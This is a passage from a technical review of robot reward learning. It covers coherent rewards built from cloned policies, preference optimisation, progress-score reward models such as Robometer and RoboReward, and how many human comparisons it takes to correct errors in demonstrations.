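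Once the reward is defined, the program fits an estimate of $Q$ to the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning then starts from the cloned policy, at a temperature $\beta$ lower than $\alpha$. If the temperatures were equal, the clone would already be optimal and training would not change it. In practice, Watson and colleagues also penalize departures from the clone instead of from the uniform prior, because policies diverged under the uniform prior. Because the policy, the reward and the value estimate are consistent with each other at the start, the method avoids much of the unlearning that occurs in other methods when reinforcement learning begins.

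On a simulated robot hand, the method matched or beat the cloned policy, while adversarial methods struggled. On three manipulation tasks, it needed up to 200 human demonstrations of mixed quality. From camera images, it solved the simpler tasks but not one that required putting a square nut on a peg. Plain cloning had also failed at that task, even with many demonstrations. According to the paper, the method apparently can't do a task if a clone trained on plenty of demonstrations can't.

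### Surviving instead of finishing

Many manipulation tasks end when the robot succeeds. Once the cup is on the far side of the desk, the run stops and the robot gets no more reward. If each step before that gives a positive reward, the robot collects more reward by never finishing.

This incentive can be strong. In the example, an action drawn from the cloned policy gets a reward of 1.58 on average. With a discount factor of 0.99, a delivery that takes 50 steps earns about 62 in total, while an arm that stays among familiar states forever, still moving roughly as demonstrated, earns about 158. The arm can depart somewhat from the cloned actions to delay finishing, since any action within two widths of the cloned one has a positive reward.

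This is consistent with the proof that shaping preserves the best policy, because the proof also includes a penalty for departing from the uniform prior. For the cloned policy, that penalty also averages 1.58 per step, which cancels the reward, so an extra step gains nothing. When the penalty is measured against the clone instead, it is almost zero, and the robot gains about 1.58 for each step it stays in play.

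The repair is to subtract the highest possible reward, so that every step has a cost. A narrow enough bell curve can be arbitrarily tall, so there is no highest reward until someone sets a minimum width $\sigma_{\min}$. Leaving aside a small term that comes from the way the network limits its actions, the bound for $\alpha$ equal to one over the number of dimensions is

$$\tilde r(s,a) \le -\tfrac12 \ln\!\Big(\frac{\pi\,\sigma_{\min}^2}{2}\Big),$$

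where $\pi$ is the number 3.14 and not the policy. At a minimum width of 0.1 this is 2.08, the peak in the table. After the subtraction, the average step costs 0.5. The delivery is now worth about −20 and the endless run −50, so finishing is better. Unfamiliar states cost 2.08 per step, which preserves the reason to return to the path.

Watson and colleagues found their method poorly suited to such tasks until they made this change. In their tests, the shifted reward did at least as well as a constant penalty per step, and it helped most when there were few demonstrations. But the shift works only if the run ends when the robot succeeds, so something has to detect that the cup has arrived. This gives the robot information about the task that the demonstrations alone do not supply.

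### A large policy that improves by practice

A vision-language-action model is a large robot policy, trained mostly by imitation, that takes images and an instruction and outputs actions. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) used the coherent reward to improve one such model, Physical Intelligence's pi-0.5. Training its billions of parameters by reinforcement learning would take too much computation, so they froze it and trained a much smaller HetStat policy alongside it.

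The small policy clones the same demonstrations, and the coherent reward comes from its probabilities. Those of pi-0.5 play no part. The arm executes the average of the two proposed actions,

$$a = \tfrac12\,(a_{\text{pi-0.5}} + a_{\text{small}}).$$

The large model plans ten actions at a time, while the small one reacts at every step. Scherer and colleagues also tried the more common arrangement, in which the small policy outputs a correction to add to the large model's action. That gave a worse reward, probably because a policy trained to copy corrections learns the large model's errors rather than the demonstrator's behaviour. Its probabilities distinguish less clearly between expert actions and others.

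They fine-tuned pi-0.5 on 200 demonstrations for each of six simulated tasks, then trained on each task for 500,000 steps, repeating this training five times. The table gives median success rates in per cent. The second column of results is for pi-0.5 when they instead gave it ten times as many demonstrations. ResFit, the strongest competing method, learns corrections to a frozen policy from a success signal.

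| Task | pi-0.5 | pi-0.5 with 2,000 demonstrations | Coherent reward | ResFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 84 | not tested | 96 | 96 |
| Coffee | 78 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Mug Cleanup | 68 | 76 | 80 | 94 |
| Threading | 14 | 2 | 92 | 0 |
| Nut Assembly | 22 | 54 | 27 | 0 |
| Hammer Cleanup | 98 | 100 | 100 | 98 |

According to the abstract, success reached at least 90% on five of the six tasks, but in these figures it did so on only four. Threading has by far the largest gain. The original model failed there because its movements varied too much just before the insertion, and the trained policy learned to line the part up first. ResFit's results varied widely, with a median of 0 and an upper quartile of 96%. The coherent reward made little progress on Nut Assembly, which is long and difficult, and adding demonstrations helped far more. Only the coherent reward kept or improved the original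 success rate on every task.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the reward. Scherer and colleagues ran a control that kept the small network, the cloning and the stored demonstrations but replaced the coherent reward with a penalty of one per step until success. It ended below the original pi-0.5 on all six tasks. However, the control also lacked the penalty for departing from the clone, so the reward was not the only difference. They mention another 2026 method, DICE-RL, that avoids early losses with a per-step penalty and no coherent reward, although they estimate that their own method needs about a third as much experience.

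They also tested the method on a physical Franka arm, which had to push a cube along a marked track with a rounded tool. The cube slips off easily, so the arm has to correct itself constantly. After 50,000 steps of practice, about 28 minutes at 30 steps a second, it succeeded almost every time. When pi-0.5 got 50,000 extra steps of human demonstration instead, it succeeded about half the time. The 28 minutes cover only the steps, so putting the cube back between attempts would presumably add time. The result also comes from one task in one laboratory. Still, the robot practised without a person steering it, so its data takes much less human time to collect.

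### Why the reward needs a head start too

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, supply a theory of why a cloned policy alone is a poor start. They study adversarial imitation, in which the reward and the policy take turns to update. Write $G_r$ for the gap in return between the demonstrator and the cloned policy as reward $r$ measures it. After $K$ updates, their bound on how far the learner falls short of the demonstrator contains the term

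$$\frac{G_{\text{true}} - G_{\text{initial}}}{K}.$$

If the demonstrator is truly 10 points better but a random initial reward gives no difference, this term is $10/K$. Cloning the policy shrinks a separate term but leaves the reward random, which does the most harm early on, when $K$ is small.

An initial reward would remove the term if it gave the right gap between the two policies' returns. A shaped version of the true reward is enough, because shaping changes both returns by the same amount. Xu and colleagues therefore start from $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, where $\pi$ is the cloned policy. This is the coherent reward at $\alpha = 1$ without the prior. If the prior is uniform, omitting it only adds a constant at each step, which leaves the gap unchanged because every run in their setting has the same length.

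Xu and colleagues prove that the term now shrinks in proportion to $1/(KN)$, where $N$ is the number of demonstrations. The proof covers only problems with finitely many states and actions. The bound also contains a factor $C$, the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the clone visits a state to how often the demonstrator does. They argue that compounding errors barely affect the reward, since the program evaluates it one action at a time. But if the clone drifts into states the demonstrator never visits, $C$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

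The experiments covered eight simulated control tasks, with a trained agent as the expert and three runs per method. Cloning the policy alone worked about as well as no pretraining. Adding the reward made learning faster and steadier. On four of the tasks, the method came close to the expert's performance with much less practice than earlier methods needed.

### Comparisons as a correction

None of these three studies asked anyone to compare two runs. Their reward contains what the demonstrations imply and nothing else, and Scherer and colleagues acknowledge that it will reinforce a demonstrator's faults, such as hesitation. Comparisons could train a correction on top of it:

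$$\hat r(s,a) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi_0(a \mid s)}{p(a \mid s)} + c_\varphi(s,a).$$

The cloned policy $\pi_0$ stays frozen, and the correction $c_\varphi$ is a neural network whose output starts at zero. The Bradley-Terry model predicts each answer from the total reward, but training with the cross-entropy loss updates only the correction. In the first round, the robot's policy would already be optimal for its reward, so the answers could be used mainly to correct mistakes in the demonstrations.

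The correction has to be large enough to change which action scores higher. If the demonstrator always passed the seated person at the same close distance, a wider path might require actions three widths from the cloned one. The coherent reward scores those actions 4.5 points below the cloned one at every step. A correction limited to between −1 and 1 can change the difference between two actions by at most 2, so it could not raise them above the cloned action, however many answers the teacher gave. A smaller $\alpha$ or a looser limit would solve the problem, but would hold the robot less closely to the imitated skill.

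The shaping term causes a subtler difficulty with short clips if people judge a clip by its total true reward, because the correction must then learn to cancel $V(\text{end}) - V(\text{start})$ before it can learn anything else. But people may judge clips differently. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compares the usual model with one based on regret, in which people judge how far a clip falls short of the best that was possible from its starting point. The regret model fit human answers better, and changes in the value of the state carried information that the summed reward lacked. The coherent reward, summed over a clip, measures almost exactly this shortfall, so if the regret model is right, the shaping term should stay in the reward.

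No published experiment seems to have trained a correction on top of a clone's log-probabilities. The closest work is *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), which adds a learned correction to a fixed prior reward. One of its priors was learned from 50 demonstrations using adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. In a simulated button-pressing task, training that reward further on comparisons got stuck at 20% success, while freezing it and learning a correction reached 100%. The sudden change of training objective seems to damage the reward a network has already learned, and freezing the prior prevents this.

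On the manipulation tasks without images, however, the imitation prior did slightly worse than priors written by a person or by a language model, and it needed more answers, probably because it gave little guidance outside the demonstrated states. It was also less robust to wrong answers. The table gives final success at button-pressing.

| Prior reward | 10% wrong answers | 15% wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
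| None | 16% | 2% |
| From demonstrations | 47% | 29% |
| Written by a person | 99% | 46% |

A program supplied the answers in these tests, usually 5,000 per training run. A person would need four to seven hours to give that many, at the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues measured. The policy also started untrained, so the experiment covers only the reward half of the two-stage method. In Cao and colleagues' one test with people, five volunteers gave 400 answers about opening a window, and learning was again faster with the correction than with comparisons alone. That test used a handwritten prior, and the volunteers saw each clip's total reward displayed above it, so their answers were not purely their own judgement. Cao and colleagues also used handwritten priors, along with computer-generated answers, for the policies they transferred to a physical arm.

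*SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar sequence to train a two-armed robot, Mobile ALOHA, on three tasks entirely in the real world. The robot learned first from guidance generated by a vision-language model and then from preferences. A vision-language model also supplied the preferences, so the method involves neither imitation in the first stage nor human judgement in the second.

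### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, uses the same inversion to do without a reward model. It puts the imitated policy in the place of the prior, under the name $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the formula becomes

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s).$$

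Suppose there is no discounting, actions have predictable effects, and a finished run has no further value. Summed over a complete run, the intermediate values cancel, and the right-hand side becomes $R(\xi) - V(s_0)$. If runs $A$ and $B$ start in the same state, $V(s_0)$ cancels too, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the policy's own probabilities:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\Big(\beta \sum_{A} \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} - \beta \sum_{B} \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\Big),$$

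where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The cross-entropy loss on the teacher's answers now trains the policy directly, by supervised learning. If training has made run $A$ three times as probable as it was under the imitated policy and run $B$ half as probable, then with $\beta = 1$ the predicted chance of choosing $A$ is $3/(3+0.5)$, or 86%.

Before training, both ratios are one and every prediction is 50%. The seed reward is therefore zero for every run, and the demonstrations act only as an anchor. A simple identity connects this with the coherent reward:

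$$\alpha \log \frac{\pi}{p} = \alpha \log \frac{\pi_0}{p} + \alpha \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_0}.$$

The first term on the right is the coherent reward of the clone. The second is the implicit reward in direct preference optimisation, so that method already learns a correction of the kind described above, but stores it in the policy instead of a separate network. It explains the answers using only this correction, whereas a residual model uses the sum of both terms.

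For example, run $A$ might swing wide of the seated person with five actions that are each three widths from the cloned ones, while run $B$ follows the clone. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the total reward gives only a 10% chance that the teacher prefers $A$, whereas direct preference optimisation starts at 50%. Starting at 50% is the better guess if the demonstrator hadn't thought about the person, but 10% is better if the close path was deliberate, and a careless answer wouldn't be enough to overturn it.

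### Versions for robots

Contrastive preference learning, which Joey Hejna and colleagues proposed in 2023, scores a clip by the total of the policy's log-probabilities, $\alpha \sum \log \pi(a \mid s)$, with later steps discounted. It usually starts from a cloned policy and trains it to score the preferred clip higher. The regret model justifies this score. Regret already accounts for how good the starting point was, so the two clips don't have to begin in the same state. The main tests used simulated arms and computer-generated answers, so they could not show whether people's answers on a physical robot follow the regret model. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) drops the separate reward network but keeps an estimate of $Q$, from which one can recover the reward by rearranging the Bellman equation.

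*GRAPE* (2024) applied preference optimisation to complete runs of a vision-language-action model, including failed ones, which behavioural cloning has to discard. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* dismisses this method because it needs pairs of runs under the same conditions. The derivation explains this requirement, since $V(s_0)$ no longer cancels when the runs start differently, and the policy gets credit for an easy start. This problem is rare with language models. In *VaPR* (2025), which trains models to reason about images, each pair consists of two answers to one prompt, and a program can generate as many pairs as needed. To get matching robot runs, a person would have to put the cup, the laptop and the chair back in exactly the same places.

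Two 2026 papers use preferences to correct more specific faults. *VISTA* uses them to tie a vision-language-action model's actions more closely to what its cameras show, and *DEFLECT* uses them to make such models robust to delays. Almost any user would share these goals, so the papers provide little evidence about whether the method can teach a robot how one particular person wants the coffee carried.

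The method also needs the probability of each action. Models that output actions as a sequence of tokens, as a language model outputs words, provide it directly, but diffusion policies need an approximation.

Another weakness is that the loss depends only on the difference between the two runs. Suppose the imitated policy chooses the preferred action 40% of the time and the rejected one 20% of the time. If training lowers these probabilities to 20% and 1%, the predicted preference rises from 50% to 91% (with $\beta = 1$), and the loss falls. Yet the robot now takes the preferred action half as often, and 79% of the time it takes an action the teacher did not compare. Some of those actions may take the arm off the demonstrated path. The anchor to the imitated policy limits this drift, but the loss applies it only to the actions in the compared runs.

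Dropping the reward model removes a difficult stage of training, which is an advantage for a physical robot. But in its plain form, direct preference optimisation learns only from runs that someone has compared. Scherer and colleagues' arm had a reward to score each attempt, so it could improve through 28 minutes of practice that nobody had to judge. A robot trained by this method could make the same attempts but would learn nothing from them until a person had compared them.

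## Learning a progress score from demonstrations, then correcting it with comparisons

A robot could learn from attempts that nobody has compared if it started with a reward model that already worked for many tasks. In 2025 and 2026, several groups built such models from large collections of demonstrations on different robots. Each model takes a video of an attempt and a written instruction, and outputs a score that estimates how far the robot has got with the task. The score can serve as the seed reward for a new task, and comparisons can then correct it.

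The usual training target needs no human labelling, because frame $t$ of a successful run with $T$ frames gets the score $t/T$. In a 100-frame recording of the coffee task, the arm might lift the cup at frame 20, which gets 0.2, and put it down at frame 100, which gets 1. A network trained on many recordings learns roughly the average score of frames that look alike, so it can score a new run without knowing how long the run will last. The robot then gets some reward for reaching for the cup and lifting it, well before delivering it.

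The label depends only on time. Suppose the demonstrator spills some coffee at frame 50 of 100 and carries on. Frame 49 is labeled 0.49 and frame 51 is labeled 0.51, so the recording trains the network to treat the spill as progress. If nobody ever spills, the network has no example of a spill and may score a half-empty cup near the goal as highly as a full one. A similar problem arises if the demonstrator always passes close to the seated person, because the labels keep rising as the arm brushes past.

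*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 robot reward models and tests 27 models on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best models' final scores ranked whole runs well enough to select and filter data. The step-by-step scores followed the course of a run more closely than the state of the task, and the survey cites tests in which such models over-reward bad behaviour or policies exploit them. It also criticises the common test of checking whether scores rise during a successful demonstration, because any score that rises with time would pass.

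### Making failures out of successes

Demonstration collections contain few failures, but a policy in training fails often. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) makes artificial failures by playing part of a successful video backwards. The program picks a frame $i$, plays the video up to that frame, then runs it back by $k$ frames. The target scores rise to $i/T$, then fall to $(i-k)/T$. If the coffee recording runs forward to frame 40 and back to frame 25, the targets rise to 0.40 and fall to 0.25. A video reversed just after the gripper closes on a cup looks much like a robot dropping it. The program also pairs videos with the wrong instructions and trains the network to give these pairs a score of zero.

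ReWiND needs about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks in the robot's own surroundings. It also uses about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a shared collection of robot data. The network receives a position marker only for the first frame, because it could predict progress by counting if every frame had one. When Zhang and colleagues tried markers on every frame, the scores followed time more closely on new demonstrations, with a rank correlation of 0.85 instead of 0.79, but the network became worse at ranking failed, nearly successful and successful runs, with a correlation of 0.71 instead of 0.82. Without rewinding, the correlation for ranking runs fell to 0.56, even though the scores still matched the training demonstrations perfectly.

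In simulation, policies that practised with ReWiND's reward succeeded 79% of the time on eight new tasks, about twice the rate with the best competing reward model. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%. A person reset the scene and told the program when the robot had succeeded, at which point the robot received a bonus and the run ended. ReWiND gives the progress score as the reward at every step, so without a large enough bonus the robot would have the same incentive to delay finishing as under the coherent reward. The reward also helped little with policies that initially did the wrong task with confidence.

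Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) object in *RoboReward* that rewinding ignores the content of the demonstration. They leave the video unchanged and change the instruction. A video of the coffee delivery might score 5 out of 5 for "carry the cup to the far side", 1 for "carry the bowl to the far side", and something in between for an instruction it nearly fulfils. They also cut successful videos short to make examples of partial progress. These two methods produced 54,135 examples, and people checked the ones in the test set.

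RoboReward scores each run from 1 to 5 when it ends. Lee and colleagues chose this scale after an experiment on three simulated tasks. Policies trained with a learned progress score improved almost as fast as those trained with the true success signal, but a learned yes-or-no score worked much worse. Five levels worked as well as a continuous scale, and people find them easier to apply consistently. Reward models that were more accurate on held-out runs produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. After training on 45,000 scored runs, the two RoboReward models came first and fourth out of 22 on a benchmark of 2,831 real-robot runs. On a real robot, the larger model produced better policies than Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but human-provided rewards still worked better.

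Rewinding a video shows a robot undoing its progress, changing the instruction shows the wrong task, and shortening the video shows an unfinished task. None of these artificial failures shows a robot completing a delivery carelessly. Every frame comes from a demonstration, so if all the demonstrators passed close to the person, the artificial failures provide no evidence against doing so.

### Predicting the steps that remain

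A policy can also learn to estimate its own progress. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, start with a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the web. They fine-tune it on demonstrations with two objectives. The first is behavioural cloning. The second is to predict how many steps remain until the goal, given the current camera images and the instruction. If $d(o,g)$ is the expected number of steps from observation $o$ to goal $g$, the reward is the reduction in that number:

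$$r_t = d(o_t,g) - d(o_{t+1},g).$$

An action that brings the arm from 40 expected steps to 38 earns a reward of 2. If the cup slips and the estimate jumps from 38 to 70, the reward is −32. The run counts as a success and ends when the estimate, $d$, falls to a very small number. In a simulated task where two arms fit a peg into a socket, the estimate rose when the robot dropped the peg and stayed high when the robot picked it up at an angle that made insertion impossible.

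Ghasemipour and colleagues explain the reward by splitting it in two:

$$r_t = -(1-\gamma)\,d(o_{t+1},g) + \big[d(o_t,g) - \gamma\, d(o_{t+1},g)\big].$$

The bracketed term is reward shaping, so it doesn't change the best policy. The rest penalizes every step, and the penalty is larger in states from which the demonstrator would take longer to finish. With their discount factor of 0.9, the penalty is 4 in a state 40 steps from the goal and 1 in a state 10 steps away. The robot therefore learns to finish faster than the demonstrator while staying in situations that the demonstrator handled well.

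In a small navigation example, the demonstrations wander through five waypoints before heading for the goal. The cloned policy copies the wandering, but after practice it goes almost straight to the goal. This is an improvement if the detour was a waste of time. In the coffee task, the same reward could also shorten a detour that the demonstrator made to keep coffee away from the laptop.

They tested the method on real robots that push blocks around a table. The cloned policy succeeded about 62% of the time with a fifth of the demonstrations, and using four times as many made almost no difference. Practice amounting to about 3% of the full set of demonstrations raised success to 87% or 88% in both cases. Each experiment took about 20 hours, with one person watching three or four robots and resetting them when a block fell off the table. On the simulated peg task, 5,000 demonstrations plus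 2,500 practice runs worked better than 10,000 demonstrations. But the cameras couldn't show whether the peg was fully inserted, so the simulator gave the robot an extra reward when it was.

The web training was important to these results. In simulation, a web-trained reward model produced better policies from 20% of the demonstrations than a model whose vision and language parts were trained separately produced from 80%. Web training also helped two robots learn to push an unfamiliar object, a toy banana, to different parts of the table. Their success rate rose from 63% to 85% in about eight hours, although no demonstration contained a banana. These experiments used no human comparisons of runs, and the reward model stayed frozen while the robots practised.

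### Robometer

Real failures are harder to use than artificial ones because $t/T$ means nothing for a failed run. The arm might carry the cup most of the way, put it down and wander back. Labelling the progress in each frame by hand would take a lot of work, but it is easy to say that the run was worse than a successful one. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, use this to train one model on progress labels and comparisons together. (This is Anthony Liang, not the Guoqiang Liang who led the survey.)

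Robometer starts from a vision-language model with about four billion parameters and takes one or two videos. For each frame of the first video, it estimates the progress and whether the task is finished. If there is a second video, it also gives the probability that the first run carried out the instruction better. The loss has a term for each output:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{success}}.$$

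The preference term is the usual cross-entropy loss, but the preference probability comes from a separate network output instead of the difference between two returns. A comparison therefore affects the progress scores only by changing the parts of the network that both outputs share.

A program builds all the comparisons. It pairs a demonstration with a failed or less complete run of the same task and marks the demonstration as better. It also pairs runs of two different tasks, keeps one of the instructions, and marks the run that matches it as better. It also pairs a normal video with a partly reversed version. A failed run without a progress label appears only in comparisons, where it is always ranked below a demonstration, so nobody has to estimate how much of the task the robot completed.

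The same approach helps with recordings that stop too late. If the cup arrives at frame 80 but the camera runs until frame 100, the delivered cup gets a score of 0.8 instead of 1. Liang and colleagues looked at ten recordings from each source to find out when the task ended. They used the least consistent sources, including one with 108,118 recordings, only for comparisons.

The full training set, RBM-1M, has 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, as well as videos of people. About 80% are expert demonstrations, and about 13% come from sources that include failures or runs of mixed quality. Nearly three quarters of that 13% come from simulators. The total counts some recordings more than once. In one source, 34,098 long recordings became 216,911 entries because each labelled part of a task counts separately.

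The test used new runs collected at three universities, in scenes that none of the models had trained on. For each model, the table gives the correlation between score and time in successful runs, and Kendall's tau, which measures how well the final scores rank failed, partly successful and successful runs. Tau is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one no better than chance.

| Reward model | Correlation with time | Ranking of runs |
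|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Robometer trained on RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| RoboDopamine | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| GVL | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| VLAC | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| ReWiND trained on RBM-1M | 0.51 | 0.01 |

If there are no ties, a value of 0.64 means the model puts 82% of pairs in the right order, and 0.50 means 75%. (The paper's text gives 0.66 for Robometer.) The second row suggests that the training method helps even without the larger dataset. Two baselines were at a disadvantage. RoboDopamine normally gets a picture of the goal, which it didn't have here, and ReWiND's small network was designed for a few demonstrations.

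The comparisons mostly improved the ranking. With progress labels alone, the ranking score on the new scenes was 0.31. It rose to 0.54 with comparisons but no failed runs, and to 0.64 when failed runs were included. The correlation with time stayed between 0.93 and 0.95, so a test on successful demonstrations would have shown almost none of the improvement.

Liang and colleagues also used Robometer to train policies on a real arm, starting from pi-0, the predecessor of pi-0.5. On a simple task, success rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, compared with 55% using RoboReward. On a two-stage task, it rose from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward brought no improvement. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the run early and reinforced the mistake. Each figure comes from 20 test runs, and a person still had to reset the scene.

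Examples of local failures can improve the model further. On a separate dataset of robot failures and corrections, Robometer's ranking score was 0.44 without extra training and about 0.80 after training on roughly 11,000 trajectories. The original vision-language model scored 0.10 after training on the same data.

But the automatic comparisons don't show which of two equally complete runs a person would prefer. If both runs deliver the coffee, both have a progress label of 1, and the program never compares them. Even if it did, the videos might not show the arm brushing past the person, because each video has only eight frames, which are almost three seconds apart in a 20-second run.

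### Updating the evaluator between rounds

Robometer stays fixed while a policy trains on it. *FIERCE* (Tan, Tu and colleagues, 2026) trains a new evaluator on the same kind of progress labels and automatic comparisons, then updates it each round with the policy's latest successes and failures. *FIERCE* also estimates the chance that the run will fail if the robot takes a proposed action.

The second estimate covers cases where progress is misleading. For example, pushing a misaligned plug towards its socket looks like progress but may jam it, and success is more likely if the robot pulls back to realign the plug, even though that looks like a step backwards. The reward combines the change in progress with a penalty for the risk of failure, a small penalty for time, and a bonus or penalty when the task ends. Tan and colleagues note that the risk and time penalties can change which policy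 is best, which pure reward shaping does not do.

In the ranking test on new scenes, FIERCE scored 0.66, slightly higher than Robometer's 0.64. The policy experiments used one training run for each condition, so we can't tell how much the results vary by chance. The updates depend on whether each run succeeded, and recording success takes less human effort than collecting comparisons. However, a delivery close to the person gets the same success label as one at a safe distance.

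### Comparing runs on qualities that people name

In Freeform Preference Learning, Torne and colleagues have people compare complete runs on separate qualities, which captures judgements that automatic comparisons leave out. The reward model takes the name of the quality as an extra input and applies the Bradley-Terry model to each answer separately. In the coffee task, a single overall answer would require a teacher to weigh personal space against speed, and another teacher might weigh them differently. A run's score is the sum of the scores of its successive stages. Each stage's score depends on everything up to that point, so an early spill can still lower the score after the cup has arrived.

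The tests of the method used 128 to 400 robot runs per physical task. The table shows how many pairs people compared and the success rates in per cent. The "overall preference" baseline used about as many answers as the full method, except on the shorts task, where matching the number would have taken too long. The last column gives results for cloning the demonstrations together with the robot's successful runs.

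| Task | Pairs compared | Qualities | Named qualities | Overall preference | Cloning successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate toast | 295 | 5 | 70 | 10 | 30 |
| Set the table | 325 | 5 | 94 | 77 | 65 |
| Fold shorts | 239 | 10 | 55 | 30 | 25 |
| Put a cube in the chosen bowl | 250 | 3 | 81 | 19 | 29 |
| Average | | | 75 | 34 | 37 |

The 38-point gain reported for the method is the difference between averages of 75 and 37 on these physical tasks. The cube task inflates the gain somewhat, because the baselines could not be told which of three bowls to use. Without that task, the gain is 33 points. With 20 test runs per method, the standard error on a single task is often about 10 points, but the method came first on all four tasks.

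Overall preferences can be hard to learn from. In the toast task, one run might pick up the toast with the gripper, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. People disagree about which run is better overall, or change their minds. When people answered separate questions instead, they gave about five answers after watching the two videos once. Each answer was about 1.85 times as fast to collect, although each pair of videos took longer in total.

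Separate scores also let the policy combine good qualities from different runs. In the recordings for one simulated task, a robot placed a nut quickly on the left peg but only slowly on the right one. The trained policy placed it on the right peg faster than in any recording. Similarly, a coffee robot might learn to move quickly from runs that pass too close, and to keep its distance from runs that are too slow.

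People wrote their own qualities only for the toast task, where they used 41 different labels. In the other three tasks they chose from a fixed list, so the qualities were less open-ended than the method's name suggests. As the policy got better at folding shorts, people's answers shifted from whether each fold happened to wrinkles and alignment. This is a practical reason to collect comparisons in rounds, because people can't judge a fold's alignment until the robot can make the fold.

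### Combining progress with human comparisons

These systems get their comparisons from different sources, and only some of them update the reward as the policy changes.

| System | Source of comparisons | Reward during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | None | Fixed |
| RoboReward | None | Fixed |
| Steps remaining | None | Fixed, while the policy improves in rounds |
| Robometer | Automatic | Fixed |
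| FIERCE | Automatic | Updated each round |
| Freeform Preference Learning | People | Updated each round with new comparisons |

None of them starts with a progress model trained on demonstrations and then corrects it with human comparisons. Freeform Preference Learning starts with a general vision-language model and learns its reward entirely from people's answers. The closest is *CLIFT*, the humanoid system that used 100 human comparisons to calibrate scores from a vision-language model.

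The progress score and the correction should work well together if the robot's reward is the change in progress. Any complete delivery starts near 0 and ends near 1, so two deliveries earn about the same total whatever route they take. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts about a 50% chance that a person prefers either one, and the person's answer can train the correction without first offsetting a preference in the seed reward. Adding up the progress scores themselves would work less well. A steady 100-step delivery would total 50.5 and a 120-step delivery 60.5, so the model would predict almost a 100% chance that a person prefers the slower one.

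The correction can still outweigh the progress score. To predict with 90% confidence that the teacher prefers a wide path, the model needs a difference in return of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, but the whole delivery is worth only 1 in progress. If the correction is a penalty of 2.2 for passing close, a close delivery has a total of −1.2, and a robot with no room for a wider path would get a higher return by leaving the cup where it is. The teacher may well prefer a close delivery to no delivery at all, but the learner can't find this out from comparisons between successful runs. It would also have to ask the teacher to compare a close delivery with a run that never delivers the cup.

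## Whether comparisons undo the errors in the demonstrations

When a robot learns its reward from demonstrations first, mistakes in the demonstrations affect that reward. Bıyık and colleagues expect comparisons to fine-tune whatever is roughly right in this initial reward, and they value a good one because it reduces the number of questions needed. Merker and colleagues object that when the initial reward is wrong, the robot has to use its early questions to correct it before it can learn anything new. Both can be right, because the effect depends on whether the initial reward is correct. The dispute is about how many extra questions a wrong one requires, and whether more comparisons can always make up for it.

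### The cost in comparisons

Suppose the learner considers only two rewards for the coffee arm, one for distance from the laptop and one for distance from the person. The second is the true one, but the demonstrations leave odds of 100 to 1 against it. In each comparison, the teacher gives the answer that favours the true reward with probability 0.8, while the false reward predicts that answer with probability 0.2. By Bayes' rule, a favourable answer multiplies the odds of the true reward by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and an unfavourable answer divides them by 4. On a logarithmic scale, the average gain per comparison is

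$$0.8 \ln 4 - 0.2 \ln 4 = 0.6 \ln 4 \approx 0.83.$$

The learner has to make up a log-odds deficit of $\ln 100 \approx 4.61$. Each comparison adds 0.83 on average, so it takes about six ($4.61/0.83 \approx 5.5$) to restore even odds. Four are enough if every answer favours the true reward. After six, the odds are still against the true reward about a third of the time.

At three to five seconds each, six answers take about half a minute. If the learner stops once the odds reach 10 to 1 in favour of the true reward, it needs about eight comparisons with the bad seed and about three with no seed. With an equally strong seed that pointed the right way, it would need none. The bad seed therefore adds five or six comparisons and the good one removes about three, so in this example a seed reduces the average number of comparisons if it is right more than two thirds of the time.

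A seed with odds of 100 to 1 would easily meet that standard if the odds were well calibrated, since it would be wrong for only about one teacher in a hundred. But the odds come from a model of the demonstrator, and a model that treats something a teacher overlooked as a deliberate choice will be wrong much more often than it predicts.

### Why the cost can be much higher

The figure of six assumes that every question tests the mistake. A learner that chooses questions by information gain may not ask such questions for some time, because it already expects a particular answer to each. With odds of 100 to 1 against the true reward, a comparison about distance from the person has an expected information gain of only 0.012 bits.

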